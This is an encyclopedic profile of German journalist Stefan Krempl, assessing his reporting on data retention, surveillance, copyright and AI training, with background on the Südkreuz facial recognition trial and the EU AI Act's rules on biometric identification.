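# Stefan Krempl, German journalist on digital policy

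## Training, freelance work and books

Stefan Krempl, born in 1969, is a German freelance journalist who writes about the politics and law of the internet and information technology. He is best known for his reporting for the news site heise online, the computer magazine c't and the online magazine Telepolis, all from the Hannover publisher Heise. His articles for Heise have covered surveillance, data protection, copyright and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence. He has also written two books on war and the internet.

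Germans call his field Netzpolitik, or "net politics". The word covers the rules of the internet, such as who may store records of people's connections or copy a film, and the political fights over those rules. The journalist Markus Beckedahl founded a news site of the same name, netzpolitik.org. According to Baito's *Netzpolitik.org*, a profile on a job board, the site has worked on digital rights and internet policy since 2002, as both a news outlet and an advocate for those rights. A reporter can cover Netzpolitik without advocating for digital rights. The site's early posts suggest how wide the field was. Beckedahl's news round-up for 24 March 2005, in *Alle Artikel von Markus Beckedahl*, linked to a Heise report on Europe's shrinking digital divide and to Telepolis articles on the spread of surveillance and on electronic media and democracy in Mozambique.

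The information on record about Krempl's training comes from a library authority record, *Krempl, Stefan 1969-*, in KrimDok, a criminology database at the University of Tübingen. Libraries keep such records to tell apart authors with similar names. This one lists him as a *Diplom-Kommunikationswirt* and a *freier Autor* (freelance author). The *Diplom* was the usual German university degree before bachelor's and master's degrees replaced it, and a *Kommunikationswirt* has studied communication, including commercial fields such as advertising and public relations. The record doesn't give the university or year of the degree. Its only cited reference is the German Wikipedia article on Krempl, so agreement between the two would confirm little.

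### The Heise titles and a freelancer's place in them

The oldest of the three titles is c't, which first appeared in 1983. Heise Gruppe's *Stephan Ehrmann stellvertretender Chefredakteur*, a press release from twenty years later, lists two editors-in-chief, three deputies, ten department heads, 48 editors and fourteen assistants, and calls c't the computer magazine with the most subscribers in Europe. It describes heise online as a site with a large news service for computer professionals and other interested readers, and as one of the most visited special-interest sites in Germany.

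Telepolis had a different character, covering privacy, science, culture, politics and the media. Armin Medosch and Florian Rötzer founded it in 1996. Ars Electronica's biography *Armin Medosch* gives the magazine's subtitle as "The Magazine of Netculture" and lists two prizes, the European Online Journalism Award in 2000 and the Grimme Online Award in 2002. The first honoured its investigative reporting on Echelon, a system the United States and its allies used to intercept communications. A writer interested in the politics of technology could thus publish both a technical news story and a long essay on the press at Heise, though in different places.

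Editors at these titles do more than write. Stephan Ehrmann, the subject of the press release, joined c't as a trainee in 1990, took charge of one department in 1998 and another in 2000, and then became a deputy editor-in-chief. According to *Malte Kirchner*, a speaker profile from the electronics fair IFA Berlin, Kirchner has been an editor at heise online since 2022, presents a video show and a podcast, and was acting head of the newsroom for a year and a half. An editor who goes by Sylvester works for both c't and heise online and co-hosts a podcast on IT security, according to CCC's *Speaker Profile*.

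A freelancer has no single employer and no department to run. For example, ZAK's *Stefan Mey*, a short biography of another journalist from a cultural studies centre in Karlsruhe, lists heise online among his clients, along with the IT site Golem, *Le Monde diplomatique*, a medical journal and a Jewish weekly. Freelancers in general live by selling articles, so it helps to have a speciality that editors will come back for. They also give up some control, because the staff decide what runs and often write the headline. An article with Krempl's byline is therefore good evidence of what he reported but weaker evidence of Heise's views, and he may not have written the headline.

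### Two books on war and the internet

Krempl's two books are *Medien, Internet, Krieg: das Beispiel Kosovo* ("Media, Internet, War: The Example of Kosovo") and *Krieg und Internet: Ausweg aus der Propaganda?* ("War and Internet: A Way Out of Propaganda?"). A further subtitle of the Kosovo book describes it as a contribution to critical media analysis. Heise published *Krieg und Internet* in its Telepolis book series in 2004. It has 237 pages, including a five-page bibliography.

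The KrimDok database combines the subject headings for the two books in one list. "Internet" and "Kosovo War" each appear twice, so both books cover these subjects. The Gulf War, the Iraq War, war reporting, newspapers, electronic forums, propaganda and the public sphere each appear once. At least one of the books therefore also covers the wars in the Gulf, and at least one covers online discussion as well as the printed press. The headings don't show how Krempl answered the question in his subtitle.

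In the spring of 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over the treatment of ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, and commentators soon called the conflict the first internet war. In *Conveying The War In Human Terms*, Lasica (1999) described the label as overstated but close to the truth. Lasica argued that American television offered a narrow range of views and much aerial footage supplied by the bombing campaign, while the internet offered deeper coverage and more diverse voices. On that view, readers could avoid propaganda by consulting a wider range of sources.

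The warring parties, however, could publish online too. *Information war likely on the Internet*, a later article in the newspaper Dawn, describes how the early hope faded. During the bombing, reports of its effects circulated through mailing lists, discussion groups and web pages. People then grew suspicious because anyone could fake such a report and every side could use the network to spread disinformation. By the Iraq War in 2003 there were also weblogs, including one by a writer in Baghdad known as Salam Pax. That weblog gave readers a view from inside a city under attack, but they still had the problem of checking what it reported.

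The dispute is about what a wider choice of sources does for a reader. More sources help almost automatically if the problem with war coverage is that television and newspapers leave things out, but they may make matters worse if readers cannot tell true reports from planted ones and lack the time or means to compare them. Both problems seem to have occurred in Kosovo. In *Konflikte online am Beispiel Kosovo*, Ballata describes traditional media so full of propaganda that they lost much of their credibility, and asks whether online news was just as one-sided or added something new. Ballata also observes that the Serbian and Albanian sides used the internet far more actively in the war than NATO or the United States did. A Western reader who went online in 1999 could well have heard the other side, though some of what that side published was also propaganda.

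## Reporting on surveillance, data protection and copyright

Krempl writes about surveillance, data protection and copyright for heise online and on his own blog. Heise labels some articles as analysis or comment, but his blog posts generally have no such label. He presumably chooses the blog's headlines himself, so they are better evidence of his views than Heise's headlines are.

German grammar also helps separate his reporting from his opinions. German reporters often put other people's claims in the subjunctive, a verb form used to show that the writer doesn't vouch for them. A claim in the ordinary form is usually the writer's own, unless it is attributed with a phrase such as "according to". English translations lose this distinction.

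### Data retention

Data retention laws require phone and internet companies to store records of everyone's connections for a fixed period, in case the authorities want them later. The records show who called whom, when and for how long, according to *Data retention*, a guide from Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI).

Germany has passed such a law twice. The first implemented a 2006 European directive. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down that law in March 2010 and ordered all the stored data deleted, but it did not rule out mass storage as such, as DW (2010) observed in an opinion piece. The European Court of Justice (ECJ) annulled the directive in 2014. A year later, the German government planned to have companies keep call data and IP addresses for up to ten weeks, the Associated Press (2015) reported. That plan became the second law, but court rulings prevented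 its use, according to an opinion piece in Computer Weekly.

The third attempt is narrower. It would require internet providers to store for three months which customer had which IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The government brought the bill to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in June 2026 (Nicolas, 2026, in *Bundesregierung*). According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the bill would also let the authorities issue a preservation order, or "quick freeze", requiring a company to keep other connection data that it would otherwise delete. The order would last three months at first and could be extended for three more, subject to review by a judge.

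In mid-November 2026 the bill was still before the Bundestag. *OpenChaos am 03. Dezember* (ike, 2026), a notice for a talk at the Chaos Computer Club in Cologne, described it as close to adoption. The small Pirate Party was still urging Bundestag members to vote it down in a press release of 16 November, *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (Piratenpartei, 2026).

The justice ministry had published the first draft on 22 December 2025, and Krempl examined it for heise online that week in *End of digital anonymity?*. He gives more space to the rest of the draft than to IP addresses. Preservation orders would cover location data and extend to messenger services such as WhatsApp and Signal. The police would need weaker grounds to have data frozen than to see it afterwards. Investigators could ask companies for passwords in cases such as murder or terrorism. They could also find out more easily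 which mobile phones had been near a crime scene. The Federal Court of Justice had limited such searches in 2024 to particularly serious crimes, and the draft would extend them to crimes "of considerable importance".

The ECJ has repeatedly forbidden the general retention of connection data. The legal dispute is about whether storing everyone's IP addresses is a serious interference with fundamental rights. The ministry argued that it is not, citing an ECJ ruling about Hadopi, a French agency that pursued online piracy. That ruling let authorities identify a connection's owner from an IP address under certain conditions. Krempl thought it "highly doubtful" that the judges would accept storage that affects every citizen.

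Heise labels the article both an analysis and a comment in its author box, so the judgements in it count as Krempl's own. He writes that the ministry's argument is "legally on shaky ground" and that "a massive expansion of digital surveillance threatens". He also quotes netzpolitik.org founder Markus Beckedahl, who complains of "general suspicion against the population" on behalf of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy, and the internet industry association eco, which warns of a "step backward in digital policy".

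One sentence in the English version, "The indiscriminate logging of user traces remains contrary to European law", appears between two quotations from eco without attribution, so a reader could easily take it for Krempl's own view. It is probably eco's, since eco (2025) made the same objection on the day the draft appeared.

Krempl presents the government's case fairly in the article but omits its best argument. He quotes Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig, who says that perpetrators of child pornography, online fraud and criminal hate speech get away far too often. He also reports the ministry's point that an IP address is often the only trace a criminal leaves, and its defence that preservation orders would apply case by case. He doesn't mention that providers keep IP addresses for a few days, if at all, as Germany explained when it notified the bill to the European Commission. This is the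 main reason to want storage as well as freezing, because providers can't freeze records they have already deleted.

Critics of that argument reply, as the piece in Computer Weekly does, that Germany's crime clearance rate did not drop when the court annulled the first retention law. But a rate for all crime could hide a change in online cases, where the IP address matters most. Krempl's article includes neither the argument nor the reply, and he quotes no police officer or prosecutor who might have made the argument.

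Krempl returned to the subject on his blog, where he had posted 309 times by early September 2026 after a silence of more than five years. His post of 5 September, *Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Krempl, 2026), reported on a Belgian case before the ECJ. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the court's judges, had concluded that Belgium's 2022 retention law was incompatible with EU law. The law let telecoms companies decide which data they needed to keep and extend the storage period. Szpunar found this too vague. He also concluded that a national court may not keep such a law in force for a transitional period.

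The post is a news report based almost entirely on Szpunar's opinion. Krempl gives Belgium's aims in one sentence (fighting fraud, misuse of networks and attacks on IT security) and quotes nobody from the Belgian government. He notes that the opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice.

Even so, the post contains a point that could help the German ministry. Szpunar accepts that a state may sometimes store data about people not under suspicion if companies keep the different kinds of data technically separate for the whole storage period, so that nobody can combine them into a picture of a person's private life. A law limited to IP addresses may meet that condition more easily than the Belgian one did. In December Krempl had written only of "certain conditions", so the later post explains more clearly how the ministry might win.

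In *Digital Networks Act*, a post of 18 November, Krempl (2026) reported on an open letter from European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Chaos Computer Club, Wikimedia Europe and other groups. They object to clauses in two proposed EU laws, the Digital Networks Act and a regulation on mobile satellite services. The clauses would let the European Commission set data retention and wiretapping duties for satellite operators through implementing acts, detailed rules it adopts without a new law. The signatories argue that an implementing act needs an underlying law to implement, and that the EU currently has no data retention law.

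Krempl attributes these arguments to the groups throughout, but the claim in his headline, that Brussels wants secret data retention for satellites, is unattributed. The complaint in the letter is that the Commission would gain the power to impose such duties, not that it plans to use that power.

### Age checks, Frontex and the intelligence services

The same gap between headline and text appears in his posts on other kinds of surveillance. *Altersverifizierung* (Krempl, 2026), a post of 8 September, covers the EU's plan for an app that proves a user's age to online services. The headline calls the plan a control infrastructure "under the cloak" of protecting young people, but most of the criticism in the text comes from EDRi. The law on the EU's digital identity wallet, on which the app builds, requires that nobody can link a person's identity to the age-restricted services they visit.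 According to EDRi, the Commission's specifications aim only to make such a link difficult. Cryptographic methods let people prove they are adults without revealing anything else, but the Commission only recommends them.

After reporting EDRi's demand for high standards of privacy and security, Krempl writes that reality looks different and that the planned system has fundamental weaknesses. He does not use the verb form that German uses for reported speech, so this passage is best read as his own opinion, although the post is not labelled as comment.

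On 19 November, Krempl posted about Frontex, the EU's border agency, on *sonst so*, the blog's front page. A draft by the European Commission would allow Frontex to ask national authorities to order platforms to remove social media posts or hand over information about them. The agency would also become a "trusted flagger", whose reports platforms must handle first. A coalition of 28 organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, wants the Commission to withdraw the draft. It argues that EU law reserves such orders for national authorities, and that platforms would treat a report from a border agency as a command to delete.

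Krempl carefully puts much of this in the subjunctive. But he quotes neither Frontex nor the Commission, and he doesn't explain why anyone wants these powers, apart from a sentence on the tasks of a planned monitoring centre. The headline again omits the attribution and describes Frontex as receiving "censorship and surveillance powers".

Krempl (2026) also reports the case for surveillance in *Geheimdienstreform*, a post of 28 September on a planned reform of Germany's intelligence services. The post draws on a statement by the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, which wants the services to pass more of their findings to prosecutors, including findings on incitement to hatred. Krempl reports its reasons in some detail. The Bundesrat argues that earlier sharing could stop extremists before they commit serious crimes. It could also spare people a second intrusion, since the police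 would otherwise have to collect data that the domestic intelligence service already holds. This second argument is strong because it is based on the same privacy that opponents want to protect. Krempl also mentions these opponents, the data protection authorities, who had warned of a dangerous build-up of powers, and notes that the Bundesrat itself wants guarantees for strong encryption.

The balance of a post therefore seems to depend on the document behind it. Krempl writes many short pieces that each follow one new text closely. A piece about an open letter mostly gives the critics' case, while one about a statement from the state governments gives the case for more powers. The article on the IP address draft is more balanced than the Frontex post, even though it is the one Heise labelled a comment, partly because he had a draft law, a minister and several critics to draw on.

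### Copyright, from upload filters to AI training

The EU's 2019 copyright directive made large platforms such as YouTube responsible for protected works that their users upload. If a rightsholder refuses to license a work, the platform must keep it off the site. Germany's version has applied since August 2021. The European Commission is considering new copyright rules.

The dispute in 2019 was about whether this duty amounts to a duty to filter. Collecting societies, which gather fees for authors and musicians, denied it in *Lizenzen vs. Uploadfilter* (2019) and pointed out that the directive never uses the term "upload filter". The digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2020) argued in a submission to the justice ministry that, with so many uploads, only automatic filters could fulfil the duty. Both points are correct, but the second matters more to users, because filters affect them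 whether or not the law names them. A paper from the Bundestag's research service describes the main worry, that filters cannot recognise irony or satire and that platforms will block too much to avoid liability.

Supporters made a better argument than the missing word when they said the directive would at last regulate upload filters such as YouTube's Content ID, which had been running for about a decade without adequate safeguards for authors or users. Digitale Gesellschaft also set out this argument. When the Bundestag passed the German law, however, Park argued in *Schlecht gefiltert* that Content ID had already shown that such filters do not work particularly well.

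Krempl covered the directive's adoption for Heise in 2019. By 2026 his posts on it dealt instead with the use of protected works to train AI. The directive lets authors opt out of "text and data mining", the automated analysis of large collections of works. *EU-Urheberrecht* (Krempl, 2026), a post of 29 September, describes a Commission questionnaire, open until 3 November, on how to make that right effective. Krempl explains that authors can object to training but lack common technical standards and registers for doing so. The Commission's options include standard opt-out signals, compulsory audits of AI developers, a duty to give collecting societies details of the training data in confidence, and a legal presumption in the author's favour when a developer breaks the transparency rules.

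Krempl's news report covers both sides' main interests. He writes that developers need legally secure access to huge amounts of data to train competitive models in Europe, and that artists and authors have serious trouble enforcing their rights. He also mentions that heavy disclosure duties could overwhelm small companies.

A few weeks later, the justice ministers of the German states made their own proposal at a meeting in Hamburg on 19 November. Krempl (2026) reported on the meeting in *Herbsttreffen*, a post of 21 November, and linked to the ministers' resolutions. The ministers want a legal right to payment whenever AI systems make commercial use of protected works, even if the works are not recognisable in the output. They would tie the payment to the output, or to the market where a company offers its system, so that companies could not avoid it by training their models abroad. In return,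 they want the federal government to consider a general permission to use works as training material.

Krempl may have a stake in this proposal. Collecting societies would distribute the money, and as a freelance journalist with hundreds of articles online, he could receive some of it. He presents the plan as the ministers' demand and, unlike in the post on age checks, doesn't give his own verdict.

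## How AI regulation became a regular subject

Of eight signed pieces by Krempl from December 2025 to November 2026, one for heise online and seven from his blog, two are about artificial intelligence. Both, the posts of 29 September and 21 November 2026, deal with the use of copyrighted works to train AI. None of the eight is mainly about AI surveillance, the burden of AI rules on industry or the danger of losing control of advanced models.

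The count is a poor guide to how much he writes about AI, because the eight pieces came from a search for his work on surveillance, data protection and copyright. Archived copies of Heise articles also often lack the author's name, so his AI reporting there is hard to trace.

It is therefore uncertain when he first wrote about AI. No signed article confirms that he covered the facial recognition trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, Germany's 2018 AI strategy or any stage of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI systems. He may well have done so, since he was already reporting on EU legislation for Heise in 2019. KrimDok's authority record doesn't mention AI, but it lists his speciality as political and legal questions about the internet and information technology, which could include it.

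### The trial at Südkreuz

Facial recognition is the most likely other route from his older subjects to AI. On 1 August 2017 the railway company Deutsche Bahn, the interior ministry and the federal police began testing whether cameras at Südkreuz could pick out wanted people by their faces. *Verfälschte Studie zur Tauglichkeit grundrechtswidriger Techniken* (2017), a press release from the computer scientists' association FIfF, opposed the trial and noted that a later phase was to add software to recognise and judge people's behaviour. FIfF also disputed the police's claim that passengers could avoid the marked test areas.

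Interior Minister Thomas de Maizière later extended the test to the end of July 2018. After it ended, Kurz (2018) interviewed Ulrich Schellenberg, president of the German Bar Association, for *Seehofer soll die Ergebnisse des Tests am Südkreuz transparent machen*. Schellenberg called automated facial recognition a massive intrusion on people's right to control their own data and wanted the new minister, Horst Seehofer, to publish the detailed results.

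Accounts of those results differ. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* reports that the test wrongly classified about one person in 200 as wanted, which would mean 600 false reports a day. The Austrian newspaper Kurier gives a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, or 179 unjustified police checks a day among 179,000 travellers. It also reports that the software recognised 80% of the people it was meant to find. The trial compared several systems, so the two error rates may refer to different systems.

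The practical problem is much the same at either rate, because so few passengers are wanted by the police. Suppose ten wanted people pass through the station in a day and the software recognises eight of them. About 96% of all alarms would concern the wrong person if there were 179 false alarms, and about 99% if there were 600. Officers could check each alarm before stopping anyone, but most of those checks would be on innocent passengers.

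The trial drew a lot of press attention. In *Imminent dystopia?*, Eireiner (2020) studied the coverage and described a heated debate about whether the technology worked and whether the state should use it at all. A reporter who already covered surveillance could follow both questions without specialising in AI.

### Facial recognition in the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, according to a Council of the EU timeline. The proposal covered far more than policing, but facial recognition became one of the main obstacles to a deal. The legal term is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example from camera footage.

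*EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) summarises the position the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. Parliament wanted to ban live identification in public places entirely. It would have allowed searches of recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes, and only with a judge's permission.

The governments wanted exceptions for the police. In December 2023 the two sides reached a deal in a trilogue, a closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of a law. The deal replaced the ban on live identification with a set of limits. The European Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also announced bans on social scoring and on AI that manipulates people. The largest fines would be €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover.

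A dispute about recorded footage followed within weeks. The German liberal MEP Svenja Hahn said the full text, which the Council had drafted by 22 December, let the police search recordings without court approval. According to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, she said this had not been part of the deal and called the text an "attack on civil rights". In his press release *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, the Pirate Party MEP Patrick Breyer said the text had also dropped the limit to serious crimes.

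The law as adopted largely supports both complaints. Article 26 lets the police search recordings for a suspect in any criminal offence. They need approval, but it can come from an administrative authority instead of a judge, and up to 48 hours after the search has begun. They need no approval for the initial identification of a suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. A court must still be able to review an administrative authority's decision, and the police may not search recordings without a link to a crime or a missing person. But these rules are far less strict than Parliament's position of June 2023.

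Parliament approved the law on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. Heise online's report on the Council vote, *Artificial intelligence*, contains a serious mistake, at least in its English version. It gives systems that carry out social scoring or manipulate behaviour as examples of high-risk AI, which companies may sell if they meet strict requirements. The law bans these practices, as Parliament had announced in a press release five months earlier.

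The report contains little about the dispute over facial recognition. Apart from a Belgian state secretary, it quotes only the president of the IT industry association Bitkom, who wanted simple, practical rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Nothing confirms that Krempl wrote the report. The initials "anw" at the end don't show who did, because initials there usually belong to the editor who handled a Heise report.

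### A Heise article on live facial recognition

The heise online article *Bavaria's interior minister calls for surveillance with live facial recognition* connects a dispute over police powers to the new European law and is closer to Krempl's older subjects. Its author is also unconfirmed, so it is evidence of Heise's coverage, not of Krempl's own reporting or views.

Joachim Herrmann, the minister, wanted the police to use existing cameras in stations and large squares. He told the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk that the system would immediately delete pictures without a match and that officers would check each match. He also pointed to the results of ordinary facial recognition. In 2023 the Bavarian criminal police used it in more than 4,600 cases and found a known person in about 1,200.

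That is a success rate of about a quarter for investigators who already had a picture of a suspect and compared it with a police database. A live system scans everyone who walks past, almost all of them innocent, so the number of false alarms matters most. The article explains how the database searches work but doesn't point out that their success is little evidence of how well live scanning would work.

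A figure from the other side is also weak. Thomas Petri, Bavaria's data protection commissioner, told the broadcaster that even with a hit rate of 98% the police would wrongly stop hundreds of people at Munich's main station. But a hit rate measures the share of wanted people the software recognises, while the number of innocent people it flags depends on the false alarm rate, which the article doesn't give. If Petri meant that 2% of all passers-by would set off a false alarm, "hundreds" would be far too low, because 100,000 passengers would produce 2,000 alarms. Judging by the Südkreuz figures, his worry is reasonable, but the 98% doesn't support it.

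The article lists only some of the purposes for which the AI Act lets police use live identification. It says that police may use it for a limited time and in a limited place to find victims of kidnapping, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a "specific and present" terrorist threat, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Article 5 of the adopted law also allows its use to search for missing people and to prevent imminent threats to life and terrorist attacks that are foreseeable but not yet present.

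The law is also stricter than the article suggests. A court or independent authority must approve each use of live identification, in advance except in urgent cases. A country must first pass its own law to allow it, so the AI Act alone gave the Bavarian police no new power. The article mentions that the data protection office knew of no draft law, but it doesn't explain this requirement, so readers could easily miss why that mattered.

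The article only hints at the legal problem with Herrmann's promise to delete pictures without a match. It quotes an official from Saxony's data protection office who says live facial recognition is clearly unconstitutional in view of what the Federal Constitutional Court has said about number plate scanning. In 2018 the court ruled, in a case about Bavaria's own police law, that scanning a plate interferes with the driver's rights even if there is no match and the police delete the data at once. By the same reasoning, deleting the pictures would not remove the interference with the rights of passers-by. But the court allowed number plate scanning when there are good enough reasons for it, so the official's conclusion goes further than the ruling.

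Herrmann is the only person in the article who argues for live scanning. Petri, Kai Engelbrecht from Petri's office, the official from Saxony and two data protection bodies all raise objections. Engelbrecht spoke directly to heise online, so the article adds some reporting of its own to the broadcaster's. Engelbrecht was more cautious than the official from Saxony and thought live recognition was possible "at best" under narrow conditions and with almost no misidentifications.

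### From simpler rules to the control of advanced models

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. One of the main changes, according to a document from the Council of the EU, was to reduce registration duties for companies whose systems are used in high-risk fields but which decide that their own system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or procedural task. This would save them paperwork, but a public register lets outsiders see which companies have exempted themselves. The Commission's questionnaire on copyright a year later raised a similar trade-off between reducing the burden on industry and preserving public oversight.

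The final text, the *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), dates from 18 June and also amends the EU's rules on aviation and machinery. At the end of July, Bergt reported in the newspaper taz that further parts of the AI Act would apply from August, but that important rules had been postponed (*Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

The Commission's AI Office and national regulators then began to enforce more of the law. They gained powers to inspect advanced models and demand technical records, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that AI companies should "get their house in order" and bring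 their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that a recall is the law's strongest measure and that the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before.

Whether companies can control the AI systems they build is a different kind of problem from the ones Krempl has long covered. Disputes about data retention and facial recognition are about what the authorities may do with information about people, and the copyright dispute is largely about consent and payment. None of his eight signed pieces discusses the problem of control or gives his own view of the risks of advanced AI.
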